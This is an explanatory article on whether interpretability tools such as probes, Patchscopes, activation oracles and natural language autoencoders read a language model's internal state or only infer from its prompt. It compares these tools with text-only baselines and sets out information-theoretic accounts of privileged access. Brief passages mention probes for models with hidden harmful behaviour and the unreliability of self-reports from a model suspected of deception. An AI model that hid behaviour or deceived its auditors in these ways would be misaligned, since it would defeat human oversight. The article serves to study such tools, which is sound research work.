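# Do interpretability tools read a model's activations or infer from its input?

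## The tools and the three places an answer can come from

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Some of its tools report on the inside of a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, by giving a score for one property or a description in ordinary language. Auditors use them to look for what a model's replies leave out, such as whether the model has classed a conversation as a test. Much of the recent argument about these tools is about where their answers come from. A description can be accurate even if it is based only on the prompt, which the auditor already has.

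Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "Just off a night shift at the hospital and I can't sleep. Any ideas?" The assistant is the target model, the one whose internal state is being studied. A researcher copies some of the numbers it computes while processing the message and feeds them to another language model, the explainer, which is trained to put such numbers into words. The explainer outputs, "the model thinks the user is a doctor."

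The explainer's statement that the user is a doctor could come from three places. The first is the target model's state, if the target represented the user as a doctor in a way that would go on to shape its advice. The second is the prompt. The target's activations may only carry traces of the words "night shift" and "hospital", from which the explainer infers "doctor" as a reader of the message might. The third is the explainer's own knowledge. The activations may convey little beyond a medical topic, and the explainer fills in "doctor" because the people who work hospital shifts in most of its training text are doctors. In that case, it would have produced the same sentence for a nurse or a cleaner.

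The prompt and the explainer's knowledge tend to work together. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the example of asking which country a person named Alice comes from. Ideally, the target's activations encode the country and the explainer reports it. The worry is that they encode only Alice's name, and the explainer supplies the country from what it learned about her in its own training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case that is harder to classify. A target model has registered several facts about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An explainer that has learned to predict users' demographics may combine them itself. It would then report a belief that the target never formed, even though the facts it used were all present in the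 target.

Researchers can't tell these cases apart by an answer's wording or correctness, so they compare the tool with an input-only baseline, a predictor that receives the same text as the target model but none of its internal numbers. (They also call the baseline transcript-only when the text includes the target's own output.) If a model given only the hospital message answers "doctor" as often as the explainer does, the explainer's success is no reason to think its answer came from the target's internal state. The explainer may still have used that state, since the target and an outside reader may well reach the same conclusion from the same message.

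### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a running sum:

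h_ℓ(x) = h_0(x) + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x is the input text and h_0 is the starting vector, which depends only on the token. The attention term Attn_k brings in information from other tokens, which in a chat model are only the earlier ones. The term MLP_k transforms each token's vector separately and often retrieves facts from the model's weights.

The prompt is hard to keep out of an activation because the token is itself one of the terms in the sum, and through attention the vector for the last token of a message can carry information about everything before it. The weights also contribute. After the name of a famous chemist, for example, the vector may encode a nationality that the prompt never mentions. A tool that receives the vector may therefore draw on what the text supplied or on what the target model added. Since the weights are fixed, the text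 completely determines the activation, so we need to define carefully what it means for information to be available only internally.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a small classifier. To build a probe for "the user is a doctor", a researcher collects messages with known answers, runs the target model on them, stores one activation from each, and fits

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are the numbers to learn, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property this amounts to finding one direction in the space of activations and measuring how far each new activation points along it. The direction can also come from plain subtraction. Barez and colleagues describe a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) for models with a hidden harmful behaviour. It starts from prompts that ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous, half with the answer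 "yes" filled in and half with "no". The average activation of the "no" prompts, subtracted from that of the "yes" prompts, gives the direction, and no example of the harmful behaviour is necessary.

A probe receives only activations, and its training rewards it for using anything in them that correlates with the labels. If people labeled users' professions by reading their messages, the probe can predict those labels as well from traces of prompt words like "hospital" and "patient" as from the target model's own representation of the profession. Even if the probe detects the target's conclusion, later layers may never use it.

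The tool's own knowledge matters much less here, because a weighted sum has no store of facts about doctors. It can still fit accidents of the training set, and probes with extra nonlinear layers can do so more. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that difference, called selectivity, and preferring simple probes. The check concerns the probe's capacity and doesn't show whether the property came from the text or from something the target computed.

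### Patching an activation into another prompt

A probe answers only the question for which someone trained it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed using a language model's own ability to produce text, with no labelled examples at all. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model on the original prompt and save the activation of one token at one layer.
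2. If necessary, transform the vector, for instance to fit a different model.
3. Run the explainer, often the same model as the target, on a separate inspection prompt that contains a placeholder token, up to a chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the placeholder's activation with the saved one and let the computation continue from there.

The inspection prompt determines which question the explainer answers. "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" leads the explainer to repeat whatever the vector at the question mark stands for, while "The capital of X is" leads it to name a capital. For the hospital message, the prompt could be "The user's occupation is X". SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao published in the same year, also patches an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it.

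The explainer is not trained for this task, so only the model's original training shapes the answer, and that training rewarded plausible continuations of text. Suppose the vector stands for France and the explainer completes the sentence with "Paris". The vector may have contained the capital, or the layers after the patch may have supplied it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information, so a correct output does not guarantee that the vector stored everything in that output. Their design does guarantee that nothing from the original prompt gets in except through the patched vector. The explainer therefore cannot read the prompt directly, but it can still recover words from the vector and complete the rest from its own knowledge. When the same model is both explainer and target, the two sources are even harder to tell apart, because the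 explainer's knowledge of capitals is also the target's and either source would produce "Paris".

Patching also has a practical weakness. An ordinary language model isn't trained with vectors from, say, its fifteenth layer in the place where the patch puts them, so the patch can distort or lose part of what they encode. This is one reason to train the explainer.

### Explainers trained on questions and answers

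In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) treat reading activations as a question-answering task. They call the task LatentQA and the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), but other papers use either name for the resulting explainer. The approach copies how developers teach language models to discuss images, with activations in place of the images.

Each training example consists of activations from the target model, a question and the correct answer. A separate commercial language model writes a control prompt, which is an instruction to behave in a certain way, such as to strike a note of triumphant hubris in the next reply. It also writes a question about how the assistant behaves and an answer, which in this example is that the assistant's replies convey self-assured victory. The target model processes the control prompt, and the researchers store the resulting activations.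 They then give the explainer, usually a copy of the target model, the question and the activations from a whole stretch of tokens, and fine-tune it to make the prepared answer more likely.

The prepared answer describes the instruction, and nobody measures whether the target model took on any hubris. An explainer that recovers the instruction from the activations and paraphrases it is therefore scored as fully correct, so this training rewards answers that come from the prompt. For some examples, Pan and colleagues mask the activations of the control prompt and supply only those of the later conversation, so that the explainer cannot simply recover the instruction from its own tokens. The later tokens still carry traces of the instruction through attention. Masking does push the explainer towards what the target carried forward, which is closer to a state of the target than the instruction's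 words are, but the prepared answer still describes the instruction.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the recipe in the hope of an explainer that can answer any question about any activation. The prompt to an activation oracle gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question, such as "What is the user's job?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

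h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the formula keeps the direction of v and rescales it to the length of h. This gives activations from different layers a comparable strength. The training set has a million examples of three types.

| Training data | Examples | Source of the activations | What the oracle must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Web pages and chat logs | The tokens just before or just after |
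| Classification | 336,000 | Seven labelled collections, covering sentiment, verb tense, true and false statements and other properties | Yes or no |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | The LatentQA conversations, in which an instruction sets the assistant's character | A sentence about how the assistant behaves |

Half of the nearby-text examples require predicting the tokens that came before, so roughly 30% of the training is practice in turning activations back into the text that produced them. This is the first step of text inversion, in which a tool recovers the surrounding text from activations and then answers from that text. Li and colleagues built the two steps as separate models. The first, trained on 8.8 million passages, reconstructs the text from the activations. The second, an ordinary language model, answers the question from the reconstruction alone. A trained explainer could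 do both steps in a single computation, without producing the recovered text for a researcher to inspect.

Karvonen and colleagues included the nearby-text task because it needs no human labels and so supplies unlimited, varied practice, much as predicting text does in a language model's original training. They did not intend it to teach inversion, and they took precautions against that. The oracle never has to output tokens whose activations it receives. In the classification data, two-thirds of the examples supply only a single activation, because the oracle could solve many of those tasks by text inversion if it had the whole sequence. This makes inversion harder but does not rule it out, since a single activation can carry a good deal of the preceding text.

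The examples that ask for the following tokens have a different bias. The right answer is what the author of the web page wrote next, even if the target model would have predicted something else, so an oracle does better by using its own knowledge of how such texts continue. The training also does not teach an oracle to express uncertainty, and it will often give an answer when it has little evidence.

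The training set has no examples whose answer lies in the target's weights and not in its text. Researchers train the oracle on activations from an original model, then apply it, unchanged, to copies of that model that have learned new facts or habits through further training. If an oracle can report those facts, it has generalised from tasks that did not require this ability.

### Natural language autoencoders

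All of these question-answering methods need someone to supply the right answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by converting an activation into text and then back into an activation. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation in a fixed prompt and produces a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor must reproduce the activation from the description alone. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from and adds a learned linear adjustment after them.

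Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here z is the description, AR is the reconstructor and E is the average over activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It samples descriptions of an activation, and training makes those that led to a better reconstruction more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting into unreadable text.

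The researchers report the quality of the round trip as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which serves here as the reconstruction score:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and reconstructions miss by 0.1, the score is 0.8. Outputting the mean every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction 1.

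The verbalizer and reconstructor cannot begin this training as unmodified copies of the target, because the verbalizer produces nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce that list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude received only the text, not the activations, so the first descriptions an NLA learns to produce are Claude's conjectures about the target. Their style (short paragraphs under topic headings) persists through later training.

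The reinforcement learning that follows rewards any description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector, whether it describes the target's state or quotes the prompt. Quoting should help a good deal, because the reconstructor began as the lower layers of the target model and would compute nearly the same activation from the same text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this strategy input inversion. They note that the length limit rules out quoting the whole input, because training uses passages longer than a description can be. For long passages the verbalizer has to select what to include, and they suggest that describing the target's processing may then be a better use of the space than quoting.

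The explainer's own knowledge is less tightly controlled. An invented detail lowers the verbalizer's score only if it makes the reconstruction less like the original, so whether a high score shows that a description is faithful needs separate study. An NLA does have one advantage over an oracle here, because no one asks it a question that could suggest an answer. If an NLA mentions a doctor when describing the hospital message, it does so without being asked about one, whereas an oracle asked "Is the user a doctor?" can agree just because the answer is plausible.

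### Asking the model itself

An auditor can also ask the target model directly, "What do you think this user's job is?" This self-report requires no extra model and no access to the activations. The target receives the whole conversation again, with the question added at the end, and computes new activations as it answers. It doesn't need to recover the prompt because its input includes the prompt.

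Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with using a follow-up question to learn what the target represented while writing its reply. First, the question lets the model combine clues it had not combined earlier. With the hospital message, for example, the model may not have represented a profession until someone asked about one. Second, the answer depends on the model's honesty, which is a poor assumption if the model is suspected of deception. They speculate that a verbalizer given a single activation has less room to make new inferences.

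Assistants are usually trained to predict text and, later, to produce replies that people or automated graders rate highly. Neither stage compares the model's self-reports with its activations, so a reply that a sensible reader of the conversation would also have given satisfies both. Some researchers nevertheless hold that a model can draw on its own intermediate computations when it answers, which Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis. If it is right, a self-report may contain information that another model, given the same conversation and question, could not supply. That other model is therefore the natural input-only baseline for the self-report.

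## What "information only available internally" can mean

Because the weights are fixed, an activation is a function of the text, h = f(x; weights), so anyone with the text x and the weights can run the model and get the same h. In one precise sense, then, an activation can't contain anything that the text lacks, and in 2020 a group of researchers used this fact to question whether probing makes sense at all. Their argument holds for questions about the text and for a reader with unlimited computing power, but auditors mostly ask about the model and have limited computing power.

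### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a property Y before any evidence, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X. The difference is the mutual information:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The data-processing inequality compares X with anything computed from it. For every function f,

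I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

When a language model processes a message, its activations at the fifteenth layer hold at most as much information about the user's profession as the message does. Similarly, a filter may make a blurred photograph easier to look at, but it can't add information about the face.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this inequality against probing. Researchers were then training probes to find grammar in the activations of BERT, an early language model, for instance whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Pimentel and colleagues proposed that such a probe estimates the mutual information between activations and grammatical labels. They then proved that this quantity is the same for the activations as for the sentence itself. The inequality already shows that it can't be larger. To show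 that it can't be smaller, they assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case an inverse function f⁻¹ recovers the sentence from the activations h, and applying the inequality to the inverse gives

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; f⁻¹(h)) = I(Y; X)

so all the terms are equal. Anyone who looks for syntax in BERT's activations therefore knows in advance how much is there, namely as much as in the sentence. A perfect probe would give insights about the language and none about BERT.

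They also rejected the preference for simple probes. A probe's average loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Control tasks with random labels are meant to distinguish a probe that finds structure in the activations from one that learns the task itself, but on this view there is no such difference.

The assumption of uniqueness has since been proved for the architecture behind current chat models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. The distance between the two activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in. The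 paper rules out the first case by constructing, for every pair of prompts, weights that give them different activations. It also shows that ordinary training never moves the weights into the set where the distance is zero. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same last-token activations. The proof does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory.

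This result makes text inversion possible in principle for almost any activation, but it is harder in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until the computed activation matches the observed one, keeps the match, and moves on to the next position. It requires the activations of every token at some layer. They leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute. A proof that one vector identifies every word of a long conversation is therefore poor evidence that a probe or an explainer can recover those words.

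### Questions about the model

Pimentel and colleagues' argument concerns properties of the text. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" whichever model processes the sentence. Auditors more often ask about the model, such as whether it treated the user in the hospital message as a doctor. Two models can differ on this when given the same message, so a reader who doesn't know the weights can't answer the question from the message alone.

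The total information from text and activation together splits into two terms:

I(Y; X, h) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; h | X)

The last term is the information the activation h adds for someone who already has the text. If that person also knows the weights, the text determines h, so the term is zero. Otherwise, h can vary while the text stays the same, and the term can be positive.

Suppose an experimenter has two copies of a model and has fine-tuned one of them to treat every hospital worker as a doctor. A coin toss decides which copy receives the message. Someone who reads only the message has no better than even odds of naming the copy. If the two copies compute recognisably different activations, one look at an activation supplies the missing bit. The data-processing inequality still holds here, but it now applies to the text and the weights together:

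I(Y; h | X) ≤ I(Y; weights | X)

An activation can therefore tell us about the model only what the weights, run on that text, would also tell us.

Li and colleagues distinguish between information that a target model removes from its input and knowledge that it adds. If an explainer receives an activation for the United States and names the dollar when asked about the currency, the activation kept enough of the input to identify the country, but the explainer may have supplied the currency itself. To detect added knowledge, the experimenter needs questions that the target model and the explainer would answer differently.

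Some questions about a model don't meet this condition. If nearly all assistants would assume the user is a doctor, a reader familiar with assistants can predict that this one did too, so the activation adds little information.

### Readers with limited computing power

Mutual information counts everything a reader could extract with unlimited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. They may still be worthless to a real analyst, whose computing power is limited.

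Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of allowed predictors, which they call a predictive family and write as V. It could contain all linear probes, or every version of one language model that fine-tuning can produce. Each predictor f takes the evidence x and assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member of the family achieves, and usable information is the reduction in it:

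H_V(Y | X) = lowest value, over f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no evidence. V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that more evidence never increases the uncertainty. Most trainable models satisfy this, since the relevant weights can be zero. If V contains every possible function, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical quantity with a fixed error variance, it gives the fraction of variance that linear regression explains, up to a scale factor.

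The data-processing inequality fails for usable information. If t is the procedure that decrypts a message X and V is a class of ordinary text classifiers, then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

even though t adds no evidence from outside. A language model's layers can do similar work on a prompt. If a user pastes in a long table of expenses and the model checks whether the total is right, a linear probe may find the result in a late activation. The same kind of probe, given only counts of the words and digits in the prompt, has almost no chance.

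Researchers describe this effect in different ways. Xu and colleagues write that computation creates usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that computation can create information, because what counts as information depends on the observer. Its example is a strong pseudorandom generator, whose output looks random to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the starting key. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, as long as everyone states which predictors they mean.

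Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this theory to answer the case against probing. They accept the inequality but deny that probing aims to estimate mutual information. A function that gives every sentence a unique serial number preserves all of the sentence's information, yet no one would expect a linear probe to extract grammar from those numbers. BERT's activations are worth probing because BERT's computation makes grammar easier to extract.

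Pimentel and colleagues anticipated this reply and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Their measurements show why one is necessary. In eleven languages, they compared how well probes could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations and from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The activation determines the word, so in theory it can't hold less information than the word's fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher than the estimate for fastText in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the lower estimates for BERT to finite training data, from which the probes could not learn to extract everything the activations held.

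### What an activation adds to the text

Usable information offers a way to measure what an activation contributes beyond the prompt. Researchers had commonly trained one probe on the activation and another on a baseline, then subtracted the baseline's score from the activation's. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. For example, an activation might encode a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. A baseline that uses the word alone predicts the usual cases, which are far more common, so it scores higher than the activation. The difference is then negative, even though the activation contains the information the baseline lacks.

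Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline and the activation, while the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros in the activation's place. With the text as the baseline, the difference between them estimates

added information = H_V(Y | text) − H_V(Y | text, activation)

Hewitt and colleagues used a smaller baseline, the vector for a single word without its context. In ELMo, another early language model, simply subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word itself supplied.

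This invented example applies the formula to a whole prompt. An auditor has many messages like the one from the hospital and wants to predict whether the target's advice will assume medical training, which it does half the time. The last column converts the uncertainty into the probability that the predictor typically assigns to the right answer (the geometric mean).

| The predictor receives | Uncertainty left, in bits | Typical probability of the right answer |
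|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 50% |
| The text | 0.50 | 71% |
| The activation | 0.40 | 76% |
| The text and the activation | 0.35 | 78% |

The probe on the activation decodes 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60 bits, more than the predictor that reads the text. But the auditor already has the text, so the activation reduces the uncertainty only from 0.50 to 0.35 bits. It adds 0.15 bits, a quarter of what the probe decodes. The other 0.45 bits duplicate, on balance, what the text supplies. Subtracting the text predictor's 0.50 bits from the probe's 0.60 gives 0.10, which is too low because it also deducts the 0.05 bits that the predictor can get from the text but not from the activation.

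All these numbers depend on the family of predictors. Suppose the auditor replaces the text classifier with a strong language model that reduces the uncertainty to 0.30 bits from the text alone, and the activation doesn't improve on that. The added information is now zero, although the target hasn't changed. If the text predictor can only count words and leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty, the same activation will appear to add at least 0.40 bits. A weak or badly trained text baseline therefore makes a tool appear to have found information only available internally.

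A more capable predictor doesn't always gain less from seeing an activation, however. One that is too simple to interpret the activation gains nothing, a better one may gain a lot, and one with unlimited computing power that also knows the weights gains nothing.

These quantities are averages over many cases, but an auditor often has to judge a single conversation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, called pointwise information. Unlike the average, it can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better on that case without the evidence. An activation that adds 0.15 bits on average may therefore still mislead the auditor about a particular conversation.

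### What can vary while the text stays the same

An activation adds information only if a reader of the text is uncertain about something that bears on the answer. Usually the reader is uncertain about the model's weights. Fine-tuning can give a model a secret, a goal or a habit that a particular prompt doesn't reveal, and two models with different training may reach different conclusions from the same words. The reader can reduce this uncertainty by learning how developers train such models or by asking the target model further questions.

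A researcher can also add a vector to an activation while the model is running, for example one that represents the concept of the sea. The activation becomes f(x; weights) + v, and the text no longer determines it. Even someone with the weights and unlimited computing power would not know about v without being told. If a tool or the model itself then detects the sea, the prompt can't have been the source.

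Some information is available only internally because the reader can't do the computation that produces it. The text and the weights fix the result, as with the total in the table of expenses, but the reader is as uncertain as if it could have been different. This kind of internal information disappears as text readers improve. An activation that seemed informative compared with a word counter, or with a language model from a few years ago, may add nothing to what a current model can infer from the same prompt.

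Some facts about a model are internal but not in its activations. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, takes effect only after the last layer. It affects later activations only through the tokens it helps to select. A probe on the activations therefore has no more information about the temperature than a reader of the text.

### Privileged compared with whom?

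Researchers often call such information "privileged", a term from the philosophy of mind. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, describes the common view that people's knowledge of their own thoughts and feelings is better than anyone else's can be. Alston's main point is that this view varies with the kind of superiority claimed. In one version, people are infallible about their present mental states, while a weaker version holds only that nobody could have grounds to doubt their beliefs about them. Merely being unable to doubt a belief is no advantage, since small children often can't imagine that their parents are mistaken. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, separates privileged access from "peculiar" access, a way of finding out that works only in one's own case and need not be more reliable. For example, I can tell that you have an itch from your behaviour or an insect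 bite, but I need neither to know that I have one.

Li and colleagues cite Alston but shift the privilege to an outsider who has the model's activations. They count information as privileged when inspecting the model's internal states reveals it and black-box access, such as prompting, does not. This standard is demanding because it excludes any secret the model would reveal if asked the right question, even if no existing transcript mentions it.

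Their text-only baseline is usually the same model as the target, given only the input and the question. It can't see the target's activations, but it has the same weights and so the same knowledge. If it does as well as an explainer, a reader with the target's knowledge didn't need the activations to answer, though a reader with less knowledge might still have learned something from them.

Work on self-report again treats the model as the party with better access to its internal states. Comşa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state helped to cause it. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too weak. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The body's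 state caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues instead require a process that gives the model more reliable information about its internal states than any process available to an outsider who has no inside knowledge of the case and uses the same amount of computation or less. If an outsider could learn the same fact only with a probe that needs more computation, the model's route still counts. As with usable information, the definition limits what the outsider may compute.

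Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold. The model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. They compare this to hunger, which other people must infer from someone's face or words. In their experiment, a model must repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed by a probe on its activations. The model isn't told what the probe measures, and the visible text doesn't reveal it. However, an observer with the weights and the probe could rerun the conversation and compute every score, so the access is privileged only relative to observers who see just the text.

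| Definition | Who has the access | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Alston | The person whose mental state it is | Anyone else |
| Li and colleagues | Someone who inspects the activations | Someone who can only prompt the model |
| Song and colleagues | The model | A third party with no larger computing budget and no special knowledge |
| Aoki and colleagues | The model | An observer who has only the input and output texts |
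| Barez and colleagues, for the privileged access hypothesis | A model that interprets itself | Analysis of the model's outward behaviour |

Whether information is privileged therefore depends on the reader. The finding that the target treated the user in the hospital message as a doctor may be privileged for an auditor who has only the message, but not for one who can also ask the target to explain its advice. The developer has the weights and the logs and can recompute every activation, so in Shannon's sense nothing in the activations is privileged for the developer. But the activations are thousands of numbers for each token, and the developer still needs a tool to interpret them.

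## Explainers compared with models that see only the text

Li and colleagues tested two explainers, Patchscopes and LIT, against a model that saw only the text. Patchscopes patches an activation into a model that hasn't been trained to explain activations, while LIT uses an explainer trained on questions and answers. On six sets of fact questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate these explainers, the text-only model did about as well as LIT and much better than Patchscopes.

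### Fact questions answered without activations

Each question asks for a fact about something mentioned in a snippet, but the snippet doesn't state that fact. One snippet is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the explainer must name the country's currency. Li and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, each as both target and explainer. LIT received the activations of all the snippet's tokens at one layer, while Patchscopes received only the last token's. The text-only reader was the same model, given the snippet and the question as ordinary text. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama, with the explainers' scores averaged over layers 1 to 15. The last column comes from the inversion experiment described below.

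| Task | Questions | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
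| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For Ministral the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for the text-only reader.

These averages give the 36 food questions as much weight as the 1,344 about athletes' positions. On both athlete tasks, LIT beat the text-only Llama by a statistically significant seven or eight points. If every question counts equally, LIT scores about 0.71 against the text-only model's 0.66 on Llama, and about 0.66 against 0.69 on Ministral. LIT may therefore gain something from activations, but a high score on these questions is poor evidence that it does.

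The target model, the explainer and the model that sees only the text all know New Zealand's currency. Li and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on such facts can detect whether a model's activations have lost information about the input, but not whether the model has added any.

### What the scoring rules reward

Li and colleagues followed earlier papers in counting an answer as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens of output. This rule puts the text-only reader at a disadvantage, because a chat model often starts by restating the question or hedging and can run out of tokens before it answers, whereas LIT learned in training to answer briefly. This may partly explain LIT's lead on the athlete questions.

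A different scoring rule favours Patchscopes. The method patches each activation into every layer of the explainer in turn, producing 32 outputs for Llama, and a question counts as correct if any of them contains the answer. When Li and colleagues patched layer 15 into the explainer's first layer only, the average over the six tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.10. They also gave a text-only reader 32 attempts at questions about invented people whose attributes they had shuffled (part of the PersonaQA dataset). The reader named the right favourite sport for 19% of these people, compared with 24% for Patchscopes. Because few sports are popular, 32 guesses will often include the right one.

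The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. Running the same jobs one after another, instead of in parallel on several processors, raised the Llama average from 0.38 to 0.49. The higher average is still well below the text-only reader's score, but a difference of a few points between Patchscopes and another method means little.

An explainer's answer can also come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to some of the questions. LIT answered that the New Zealand coin's currency was the shekel when the question asserted that it must be, but answered that it was the New Zealand dollar when the question only suggested the forint and expressed doubt. An auditor who asks an explainer a leading question may therefore get the suggestion back as the answer.

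### Answering from rebuilt text

LIT never received the snippets as text. Li and colleagues' inversion experiment tested whether recovering the text from activations would be enough to answer the questions, without any special ability to interpret activations. Their inverter, a copy of Llama trained on layer-15 activations, rebuilt the snippets in the fact questions, which it had not seen in training, and an ordinary Llama model answered from the rebuilt text.

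Text rebuilt from the activations of every token was nearly perfect, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Answers based on it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's answers and those based on the original snippets. A reader that Li and colleagues had also fine-tuned on LIT's training questions, with text in place of activations, did worse, at 0.54.

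Other work confirms that text is easy to recover when every token's activation is available. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports recovering 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, at about 27 seconds per token. That method needs the target's weights. An explainer isn't given those weights, but one that starts as a copy of the target has nearly the same ones.

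A single activation gave much poorer text, with BLEU scores of 13 from T5, an older and smaller model, and 6 from Llama. The inverter usually recovered the form of the snippet but got the details wrong. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year. Both are football grounds, so the reconstruction would still give the right answer to a question about the sport. Answers from T5's reconstructions scored about 0.3 on average, less than Patchscopes with 32 attempts but about three times what Patchscopes scored with one.

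These two results show that inversion would be enough to produce most of the scores, so the scores can't rule it out. Neither result shows that LIT or Patchscopes actually works by inversion. Li and colleagues say a reconstruction might also carry extra information about the target's processing, but they consider this unlikely because they trained the inverter only to reproduce the text.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turned the same two steps into a tool and recovered much more from a single activation. Their inverter reconstructs passages of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation, and a separate model uses each reconstruction to answer one question about the passage's gist and one about a detail. After ordinary training on Llama activations, the method scored 0.46, between an activation oracle at 0.42 and LatentQA at 0.48. The researchers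 then sampled eight reconstructions of each passage and trained the inverter to prefer those that kept the right names and numbers and let the second model answer correctly. After four rounds, the score rose to 0.61. An inverter built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which is from a different model family, reached 0.62.

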